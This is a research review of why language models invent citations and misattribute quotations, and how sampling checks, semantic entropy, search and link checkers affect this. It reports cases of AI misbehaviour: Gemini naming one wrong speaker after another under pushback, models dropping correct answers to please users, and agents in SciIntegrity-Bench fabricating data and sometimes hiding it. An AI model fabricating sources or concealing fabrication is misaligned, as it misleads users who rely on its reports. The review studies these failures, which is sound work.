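Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. If a model credits a finding to the wrong paper 60% of the time and to the right one 40% of the time, a temperature of zero will probably make it name the wrong paper almost every time. If the percentages were reversed, it would nearly always name the right one. A low temperature therefore pushes p for each question towards 0% or 100%, as in the last row of the table. Repeating the question then adds little risk and reveals little, because the answer rarely changes.

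Experiments have not identified a single best temperature. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked Pythia-12B, an older base model, to list up to 25 answers to questions with at most 15 correct answers. As they raised the temperature, the model repeated itself less but gave more false answers and fewer correct ones.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 newer models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Some questions were about things the supplied documents never mentioned, so any specific answer was made up. In 53% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, the fabrication rate was lowest at a temperature above zero. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. The count doesn't support this, because it compares zero with the best of three higher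 settings. If temperature made no difference, one of those three would have the lowest rate about 75% of the time.

In Roig's tests, accuracy depended far more on the model than on the temperature. Changing the temperature rarely moved a model's overall accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. Neither study tested citations.

### Using repetition as a test

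Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used the variation between runs to detect false statements without looking anything up. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They then had GPT-3 write each passage another 20 times at a temperature of 1. For every sentence in the original passage, they asked ChatGPT whether each of the 20 new versions supported it. A sentence that 3 of the 20 supported would score 17/20, or 0.85, where 1 means the sentence is probably false.

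The scores identified false sentences well. Their area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure that combines how many false sentences a method catches with how often the sentences it flags are false, was 93.4 out of 100. Random scores would have reached 73.0, because 73% of the sentences contained an error. Most of the benefit came from the first few versions. The correlation between the scores and human judgements of whole passages was 0.76 with four versions and 0.78 with twenty. Checking each passage against the opening of the real Wikipedia article instead worked better, with a correlation of 0.86.

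#### Asking who wrote it

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, applied the idea to citations. They chose 200 computer science topics at random and asked six models to list the titles of five existing references on each topic, which produced 1,000 titles per model. A title counted as real if a Bing search for the exact wording returned any results. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and each one's judgments matched the Bing results for at least 99. By the Bing test, GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and GPT-3 73.6%.

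The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways:

- **Direct questions** asked whether the reference existed. One version asked outright, another explained that a language model had produced the reference, and a third also showed other references for comparison. The model answered each version ten times, and the score was the share of answers that said "yes".
- **Indirect questions** asked who wrote the work, in three separate conversations. The model then compared the author lists in pairs and estimated how far they overlapped, from 0 to 100%. The score was the average overlap, and a reply without a list of authors counted as zero.

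The indirect method is borrowed from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for descriptions instead of a yes or no. A model can easily answer "yes" ten times about a paper that doesn't exist, but it is less likely to produce the same invented authors three times. For instance, a model asked about "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" listed four authors in one conversation and three entirely different people in another.

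For GPT-4, asking about authors and asking directly worked about equally well. Given one real and one invented title, the author question would rank them correctly about 88% of the time, and the simplest direct question 89%. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the author question worked better than any direct question. Combining the two methods gave the best results for every model, but neither method was much use with the smaller Llama 2 models.

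Agrawal and colleagues also printed random samples of titles with their author scores. Counting the zeros shows what the test misses:

| Model | Invented titles with no author overlap | Real titles with no author overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| ChatGPT | 23 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

A model may produce a real title but not its correct authors, so a user who discarded every title that scored zero would lose some real works. The more dangerous error is to accept an invented title because the model names the same authors each time. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three conversations credited it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The invented title was similar enough to the real one to elicit their names.

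Agrawal and colleagues infer that hallucination is not entirely a training problem, because the same model can often distinguish real titles from invented ones when questioned differently. They describe their methods as "only partially reliable and impractically expensive" and note that searching a publication index would be more accurate.

#### Grouping answers by meaning

Answers can differ in wording and still agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by sampling ten answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. Semantic entropy then measures how spread out the groups are:

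SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A high value means the model is probably guessing.

Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that ignored meaning. The grouping can go wrong when answers differ only in detail. One model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method treated the difference as uncertainty. References would often cause the same problem, since one answer may give an author's full name and another only initials.

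Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. Their method is not meant to detect errors that a model learned from its training text and repeats every time.

### How the test performs on newer models

Two later studies suggest that repeated errors are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model gave at temperature zero and then repeated, though not always in the same words, in all 15 further samples. They compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that pattern holds for references, repeated errors will make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger.

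Semantic entropy separated correct answers well from errors that varied across responses, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. On errors that repeated, it scored between 0.36 and 0.54. These low scores are expected, because semantic entropy measures variation in meaning and Tan and colleagues selected the repeated errors for their consistency.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions. On GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored only 0.48 to 0.62. For 39% to 99% of the questions that produced a hallucination, depending on the question set, all the sampled answers fell into a single group, which always gives an entropy of zero.

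Some of that agreement is probably an artefact of how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues used a numerical measure of similarity, which can group two sentences together even if they differ in a name or a figure. On their financial summaries, standard semantic entropy scored 0.49 for GPT-5.4, while a method that kept the finer differences between the same answers scored 0.75. The answers evidently varied in ways that the grouping hid. A citation checker could also wrongly group two references that differ only in the year.

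Both studies show that newer models still make consistent errors, but neither included requests for references, so they don't measure how often a newer model repeats an invented citation.

### Filtering references by repetition

The largest test on citations is Naser's. References that a model gave in only one of three runs of the same request matched a real work 28.6% of the time. Those that recurred in at least two runs matched 88.9% of the time. Agreement between models gave a similar result:

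| Models naming the work | Share matching a real work |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
| Two | 87.4% |
| Three or more | 95.6% |

A user with access to one model can apply the first filter by sending two extra requests. Both filters also discard real papers, probably obscure ones in particular, because the models favoured highly cited work.

The contrast between one mention and several is probably overstated. Naser counted distinct titles, so a real paper with a slightly altered title could look like a work that only one model had named, and could also fail the strict matching rule. Naser also does not report the filters' results separately for the task in which models picked references from a supplied list. If the calculation included that task, some of the agreement came from the list rather than from what the models had learned.

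Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they come from the same developer. Naser measured the overlap between two models as the number of titles both produced divided by the number either produced. The overlap was between 0.15 and 0.25 for most pairs, but 0.54 for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Tan and colleagues compared two unrelated models and found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated one.

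### When a false reference keeps coming back

After filtering, 11.1% of the references that recurred across runs and 4.4% of those that at least three models cited still had no match. Some of these are real works that the checking program missed, so the true share of fabrications is probably lower. But a user may see no reason to check these references again, because they have already passed the filter.

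Repeating a request more times doesn't remove all invented references. In a hypothetical list of 100 references, 50 are real and recur in every run, 45 are invented and have a 10% chance of recurring in any later run, and 5 are invented but always recur. Keeping only the references that appear in a second run leaves a list that is 84% real. Requiring a third run as well raises this to 90%. Further runs can't raise it above 91%, because the five inventions that always recur stay in the list.

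Sending the request to other models helps if they make different errors, but not if they all learned the same one. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations in published research, found one that had appeared in 16 papers at leading AI conferences and had been cited 220 times. The wrong title probably came from a button that generates ready-made citations. Models trained on those papers could all learn that title and repeat it in every run. They could also all learn to credit Voltaire with the line that people wrongly attribute to him, and a user who compared several models would get the same wrong answer from each.

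## What happens when a user keeps pressing or supplies false material

In *Adventures With AI* (2026), Jon Wiener, a contributing editor of The Nation, describes trying to trace a quotation with chatbots. He had saved a passage beginning "Minnesota shifted the political landscape in unfathomable ways" without noting who said it. When he asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, it credited the passage to Bruce Springsteen at a "No Kings" protest rally in St. Paul. Wiener checked the video and replied that Springsteen had not said it. Gemini agreed and named Senator Bernie Sanders. When Wiener rejected Sanders too, Gemini named the writer Naomi Klein, supposedly speaking at the same rally. Wiener pointed out that Klein was not there, and Gemini apologised and named Ezra Levin, a leader of Indivisible, the organisation behind the rallies.

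Wiener then asked for a source, and Gemini withdrew the attribution to Levin, calling it a hallucination. When he suggested that the words might not come from the rally, Gemini attributed them to Klein again, this time at a benefit connected with pipeline protests. He asked for a source again, and Gemini withdrew the attribution to Klein a second time. It added that the St. Paul rally of March 28, 2026, which according to Wiener 200,000 people had attended, had never happened.

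The free versions of Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude did not name anyone. Copilot replied that no record of the sentence existed anywhere, which a search could not establish. Claude replied that it could not find the quotation and suggested, among other things, that an AI tool might have made it up.

This is a single case, so it can't establish an error rate. Wiener did not press Copilot or Claude for a name, so we don't know whether they would have given one if pressed. The article never identifies the real speaker, and Wiener does not report checking whether it was Levin. Gemini withdrew Levin's name because Wiener asked for a source, without any new evidence, so the withdrawal is no more reliable than the attribution.

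### Why a correction can bring another wrong name

A chatbot normally receives the earlier conversation as part of its input each time it replies. Gemini's first answer placed the quotation at the St. Paul rally, and that detail stayed in the input for its next answers, so people connected with the rally were likely candidates. Each of Wiener's corrections ruled out one name but left the original request for a name in place.

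When a user keeps pressing, each answer can depend on the earlier ones, unlike resampled answers, so the formula for repeated attempts does not apply. A changed answer is also weaker evidence of guessing than it is under resampling, because the user's objection may have caused the change.

Post-training probably adds to the problem by making models more likely to agree with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for its origin in 13 versions of small open models, from base models to final releases. They asked multiple-choice questions and then objected to the answers without giving a reason or an alternative. The base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every post-trained version dropped them more often than its base model did. When the objection named another option,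 most post-trained models gave up answers they had strongly favoured about as often as answers they had barely favoured. A user therefore can't assume that a model changed its answer because it was unsure of the first one.

Gemini's explanation to Wiener was that it had been "smoothly stringing together words" that sounded probable. This may be roughly right, but Gemini generated it in the same way as the false attributions, so it is not independent evidence of what went wrong.

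### How often models give way

By 2023, researchers were measuring how language models respond when users challenge their answers. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues followed a model's answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" and found that models often changed their answers and became less accurate. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and traced it partly to human raters' preference for agreement. Yao and colleagues review early studies in which chatbots dropped between 10% and 80% of their correct answers when challenged, depending on the model and the wording.

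In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o for being too agreeable, as Parikh (2026) recalls in *Conduct Under Pressure*. Parikh tested about 60 models on nine scripted conversations, each with four turns of pressure. Newer and more capable models gave way less often, and the correlation between giving way and a general index of capability ranged from −0.64 to −0.69. Newness and capability are so closely related that Parikh couldn't tell which matters more.

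Recent rates still vary enormously with the question. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight current models with their extended reasoning switched off. A scripted user asked a question and then pushed a particular answer three times. Leaving out conversations in which the model already agreed at the start, these shares ended with the model endorsing the user's answer:

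| Kind of question | Share endorsing the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Plain fact | 1.3% |
| Exact value of something nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | 13.1% |
| Logic puzzle that takes many clues to check | 29.7% |
| Personal choice | 77.0% |

The low figure for plain facts fits the Brennan Center's finding that chatbots resisted pushback on election conspiracy theories. An untraceable quotation is probably closer to the unmeasured case, because the model has nothing to check the user's claim against.

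Models gave in during 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they could not solve and 3.5% of those about hard puzzles they could. The two models tested with reasoning set to maximum never gave in on these puzzles at that setting. Reasoning can solve a puzzle because all the clues are in the prompt, but it can't recover who said a quotation if the model never learned that. For attributions, the closest equivalent to reasoning is a search.

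*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates in tests where a language model played a persistent user with a mistaken belief for up to 25 turns. Each question contained a false assumption, and a model failed if it eventually asserted that assumption as true. Within five turns, the failure rates of four commercial models ranged from 25% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within 25 turns, they ranged from 65% to 97%, with the same two models lowest and highest. These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model lacked the right answer from the start.

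Conversation length does not fully explain the gap between the SPINE rates and the 1.3% for plain facts, because the SPINE rates were already high after five turns. The questions also differed, and SPINE's simulated user had to answer each reply with a new argument. In a comparison by Tang and colleagues, this adaptive user produced many more failures than a prewritten script.

The studies also disagree about emotional appeals, which Tang and colleagues link most closely to weakening answers. But their simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's answers were already weakening. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues assigned the tactics and kept the rest of the wording identical. In their test, plain repetition worked slightly better than emotional appeals or bad arguments.

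A model can also give in while its reasoning still contains the correct answer. In one SPINE conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the lights detect metal, then gave in at turn 12. In its reasoning, it called agreement a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but the reply did not include one. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed.

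Small changes in a test's design can affect how often models give way. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while an explicit false claim changed 15% to 34%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of another test, found that moving wording from the user's objection to the original question affected two models differently. Comparisons within a study are therefore more useful than a general rate.

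### When an objection improves the answer

Most of these studies count the correct answers that models abandon, but an objection can also lead a model to fix a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects in four small open models. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, k the share of right answers that the model abandons after an objection, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The change in accuracy is then:

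change = (1 − a) × c − a × k

When Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens before its final choice, 66.0% of its initial answers were right. It abandoned 13.6% of those and corrected 43.2% of the wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. With a limit of 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

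Lee's questions were multiple choice, so the right answer was always among the options, whereas users who ask who said something usually don't provide options. Suppose a model names the right speaker for 30% of quotations, and when users object, it abandons 10% of its right answers and corrects only 1% of its wrong ones. The objections then lower its accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

A correction rate that low is realistic for questions without answer options. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong both initially and when asked again. Asking repeatedly up to the fifth turn fixed two of the errors, and starting a new conversation fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. In further tests on four models, no method that left out the answer fixed more than 15% of such errors by the study's main scoring rule.

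When the user suggested a plausible wrong answer, the model often gave up a correct one for it. Saying only "I think that's wrong" made the model's answers unstable without steering it towards the truth. Something similar happened to Wiener, who told Gemini which names were wrong but could not supply the right one.

Offering Qwen2.5-7B the option to abstain did not fix any of the 81 errors either. The model abstained on 94% of them, but also on 62% of the questions it had been getting right. That might be acceptable to a user who mainly wants to avoid false attributions, but not to one who wants as many correct names as possible.

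In Tran's tests, one retrieved sentence containing the answer fixed 67% to 76% of the persistent errors, while a sentence without the answer fixed at most 12% by the main scoring rule. Asking a chatbot to search again therefore helps only if the search finds the missing information.

### Longer conversations that require citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations where they are told to support their factual claims with citations in the text. It has 950 opening questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The simulated user asks for more information but has no instructions to dispute the answers, so the benchmark measures the effect of a longer conversation more than the effect of pushback.

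For each of the three subjects other than programming, the researchers sampled 100 conversations and up to five cited claims per answer. A program with web search then checked whether the cited work existed as described and whether it supported the claim. A claim counted as hallucinated if it failed either check. For example, one answer cited a real paper about a set of test questions and claimed that the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper stresses that their answers should not change over time.

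Programming answers seldom cite sources, so there the researchers counted answers containing invented software packages or functions. The table gives the hallucination rates for two leading models of late 2025:

| Model | Court cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
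| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Most of these failures involved what a source supports, not whether it exists, so the rates don't measure how often citations were fabricated. On the research questions, web search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures include corrupted citations as well as invented ones, because the checker also rejected references with wrong details. The share of claims with unsupported content fell less proportionally, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude.

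After a search, a wrong answer is more likely to cite a real paper that does not support the claim than a paper that does not exist. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found. On about 120 claims, the checker agreed with two human readers 97.0% of the time about references but only 87.9% of the time about content.

For the three subjects that required citations, hallucination rates generally rose in later answers. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 later repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. Since the models did not repeat most of these references, direct repetition can explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have asked for more obscure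 details.

In the programming conversations, by contrast, later answers contained fewer hallucinations. Those conversations tended to narrow from a whole program to one function or error, which left less to invent. A follow-up that narrows the task may therefore help.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about obscure real ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the real ones. As with Claude 3.5 Haiku, partial familiarity with a subject seems to make hallucination more likely than no familiarity does.

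### Prompts that forbid an admission of failure

A prompt can also apply pressure before the model's first answer, by ruling out an honest admission of failure. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested this with AI agents, models that can run code and edit files. Each agent had to write a scientific report from a data file that was empty or far too small, so the only honest response was to explain that the analysis was impossible.

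One version of the prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. The other left those instructions out. Seven models each attempted three tasks three times under both versions, which gave 63 runs per version:

| Outcome | Failure reports forbidden | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Report completed with made-up data | 36 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| Fabrication not disclosed | 13 of 63 | 2 of 63 |

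Removing the pressure made agents much more likely to admit what they had done, but hardly changed how often they completed a report with made-up data. The 63 runs repeat only 21 combinations of model and task, and in nearly every combination the agent made the same decision about making up data each time, so the runs provide less evidence than 63 independent ones would.

The experiment concerns invented data rather than citations, but it suggests that removing a ban on admitting failure may not be enough to stop a model from inventing something. In Naboulsi's study, telling the model in one sentence that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut fabrication substantially. Nobody has compared the two changes on the same citation requests, but explicit permission to abstain looks more promising than just removing the pressure.

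### Invented sources in the prompt

A user may attach a source to a false claim, knowingly or not. Yao and colleagues found that even base models gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source. Deference to sources therefore seems to begin before post-training, unlike the tendency to drop an answer after a bare objection.

Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, built a test called FalseCite from about 82,000 false claims. They presented each claim alone, with a randomly chosen citation, or with one that matched its subject. A citation here was a phrase crediting the claim to a named organisation or publication. They tested two small models from 2023 and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

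| Citation added to the false claim | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 34.6% | 24.0% |
| Chosen at random | 77.9% | 53.3% | 63.6% |
| Matched to the subject | 70.8% | 45.8% | 61.0% |

The figures show the share of answers that another model, GPT-4.1, classified as hallucinated. Adding a fake citation raised the rate in every case, and GPT-4o-mini had the largest increase despite starting with the lowest rate. But GPT-4.1 could not look anything up and was only 75.2% accurate on a separate test of hallucination detection. The fake citations may also have caused it to misclassify some answers, so the size of each increase is uncertain.

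FalseCite contains only false claims, so it can't show whether a citation makes a model more trusting or just less accurate. The benchmark in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) pairs both true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations. It has 220,564 prompts on general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Three of the seven models answered all of them, and the other four answered a balanced sample of about 15,000.

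The effect of a fabricated citation depended on whether the claim was true:

| Model | Errors on false claims | Errors on true claims, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | fell | +22.3 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | fell | +19.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | fell | +15.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | rose | +10.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | rose | +3.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | rose | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | no clear change | +3.2 |

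On false claims, fabricated citations lowered the error rate by 6.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 13.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest increase for any model was 4.6 points. On true claims, fabricated citations raised the error rate in all seven models.

Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as a response to "authority pressure", but deferring to a citation would make a model more likely to accept a true claim. For the first three models in the table, a better fit is that a citation makes the model more likely to reject the claim beside it, whether true or false. Those three models improved on false claims and had the largest increases in errors on true ones.

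Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so the models were not simply detecting fakes. Invented articles had about the same effect whether the journal named was obscure or famous.

A small language model judged which answers were errors. It received the correct label and details of the source but could not look the source up, so its judgments call for some caution. Khurana and colleagues say every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations, but their own figures contradict this. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24.1% of those prompts but on 42.2% of false claims with no citation.

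Both benchmarks measure how models respond to claims that include citations, not how often models invent citations themselves. A model could reject every fake source in a prompt and still make up a reference when a user asks for one.

### Users who want a false attribution

Wiener wanted the right name, but some users want a quotation attributed to someone who never said or wrote it. A hostile user can treat the false attribution as settled, attach an invented source, rule out refusal and answer each objection with a new argument. None of these studies tested that combination of pressures on requests for quotations.

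Three of Parikh's scripted conversations are close to this case. In one, the user asks for a reference letter in a former manager's voice, signed with her name, and says she agreed to it but is not answering messages. In another, the user wants five customer reviews in different voices to post on Google. In the third, the user asks for a misleading account of how a study chose its data. Across the three conversations, models gave in and wrote the requested text in about 23% of runs on average. This is not a typical rate for such requests, because Parikh picked conversations where models had behaved differently in a trial.

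When models wrote the fake reviews, they did so in their first reply 79% of the time, before the user had pressed any further.

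## How often citations are invented

Researchers measure invented citations in the answers models give in tests and in the reference lists of published papers. In recent tests without web search, some models invented about a tenth of their references and others nearly all of them. In published papers, the share of invented references is usually below 1%, probably because people found most of the references themselves and removed some of the false ones.

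### References from memory

In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of the references it gave for academic questions and GPT-4 invented 18% (cited in Naboulsi). Researchers still quote these figures, but both models are long out of date, and many later models have done worse than GPT-4 did in that test.

*GhostCite* tested 13 models from 13 developers, most of them released in 2025. Each prompt asked for 10, 20 or 30 references in one of 40 areas of computer science. A program then searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web:

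| Model | Share of references invented |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.23% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.84% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.52% |
| Kimi K2 | 41.86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.84% |
| GPT-5 | 50.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.47% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 71.90% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 78.64% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.98% |
| Phi-4 | 87.47% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 94.93% |

The researchers checked 800 of the program's decisions by hand. All 400 references it accepted were real, and it wrongly rejected 8 of the other 400. The study's rates of invented citations are therefore much less inflated than Naser's, which ranged from 11.4% to 56.8% across ten models on a mix of tasks.

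A model's average rate is a poor guide to its rate in any one subject. DeepSeek V3.1 invented 2.6% of its references in computer vision but 52.5% in the catch-all category for other computer science. GPT-5 reached 93.0% in digital libraries, the hardest area on average. Grok 4 Fast invented every reference it gave in artificial intelligence, mostly by recombining the example papers in the prompt, so this result may reflect the prompt more than the model's knowledge.

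As in Naser's study, the rate was higher for recent papers. Of the references dated 2000, 27.61% were invented, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025.

Topaz and colleagues included newer models in their missing-reference test, again without web search. The test used 69 passages from biomedical papers, and 55.4% of the 24,518 responses contained a fabricated reference. Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest rate at 98.4%. The five models first released in 2026 did better as a group, but still fabricated references 35.3% of the time and got every checked detail right only 31.8% of the time.

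Finding a real paper and describing it correctly were separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gave a real paper with a working identifier in about 77% of responses, but Opus listed the authors correctly for 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet for 28.7%.

The passages may have made the task unusually hard. In 50 of the 69, the missing reference was itself a fabrication that had appeared in print, so perhaps no real paper fitted well. A writer who asks for a source for a well-established finding would probably see fewer invented citations.

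The newest models in that test date from May 2026. For later ones, the closest evidence comes from law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) asked models to decide questions from Thai court cases and cite the relevant sections of Thai statutes. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented 1 of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon invented 1 of 3,692.

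These rates are far below those in the tests on papers, but statutes are an easier case. Sections of a law are numbered in sequence, so even a wrong guess often matches a real section, whereas a guessed paper title almost never matches a real paper. The results suggest that the newest models rarely invent statute sections, but they don't show how often the same models would invent papers.

### What search and correction achieve

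*GhostCite* found no consistent effect from web search, step-by-step reasoning or the number of references requested, and concluded that hallucination is a fundamental limit of what the models know about the literature. Its test of search was too weak to support that conclusion. The researchers switched on search and step-by-step reasoning together, so they could not separate the effects of the two. They also used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, and they acknowledge that its settings may not have activated the companies' own search tools.

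Models rarely invent references when they are given the right records. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave 11 models a set of papers and asked them to cite about ten. Each model's average rate of citing something outside the set was at most 1.12%, and five models never did so. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was 0.09%, compared with 10.2% when citing from memory in the test by Topaz and colleagues. A real search is harder because the model has to find the right records before it can copy them.

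#### Links from search tools and research agents

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten commercial systems that do search, and checked web links instead of papers. They counted a link as hallucinated if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy. By that measure, the systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links.

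Two of the ten were deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. Together they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models. The pooled rate mostly reflects Google's agent, not agents in general, because it supplied 73% of the two agents' links.

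Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may blend the addresses of several pages it has read, while OpenAI's may be limited to citing pages it has visited. They could not inspect either system to check.

They describe their rates as lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as invented. They did not check whether the working links supported the claims beside them. *HalluHard* found that models with search more often cite a real source that doesn't support the claim than invent a source.

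The researchers then gave three models a program that tests links, so they could replace bad ones before answering. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.6% figure is doubtful, because the paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were hallucinated, and hallucinated links are a kind of broken link. GPT-5.1 also gave only 11.1 links per question with the program, compared with 46.4 in the main test, so it may have dropped many bad links instead of replacing them.

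A checking tool helps only if the model acts on the results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, used the same program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 hallucinated links remained.

#### Copying a bibliographic record

Rao and Callison-Burch gave models the easier task of filling in the details of a named paper in BibTeX, a standard reference format. Most of the errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the details, even though they searched the web for 97.4% of the records. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% on famous older papers to 41.4% on recent ones.

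To correct these errors, a program called clibib fetches the publisher's own record using the paper's identifier, and the model revises its draft to match. This raised the share of fully correct records from 50.9% to 78.3%. It worked best as a separate step after the search. When the model searched and corrected in one step, it introduced errors into 4.8% of the details it had previously got right, compared with 0.8% when the steps were separate.

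The size of the gain is less certain than it looks because the researchers also used clibib to build much of the answer key, although they checked many records against other databases. A mistake in clibib's records could therefore appear in both the answer key and the "corrected" reference and be counted as right.

### Newer models that cite more

A model can become more accurate per reference and still give its users more false ones. Son, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, came across this while collecting research-level mathematics problems for training models. They gave 90 of the problems to older and newer models from three open families. The prompt said only to solve the problem. It did not ask for references, and the models had no internet access. An AI agent with web search then checked each source that the models mentioned:

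| Older and newer model | Mentions of sources per answer | Fake mentions per answer | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V4-Pro | 4.9, 57.8 | 0.5, 11.6 | 10.2%, 20.1% |
| Kimi K2, K2.6 | 1.9, 60.0 | 0.1, 8.3 | 5.3%, 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5, 36.7 | 1.4, 7.7 | 21.5%, 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3, 32.7 | 4.5, 4.8 | 22.2%, 14.7% |

The number of fake sources per answer rose in all four pairs, but the share of sources that were fake rose in only two. The clearest example is the larger Qwen model. Its share of fakes fell by a third, but its answers included so many more sources that the number of fakes per answer still rose slightly.

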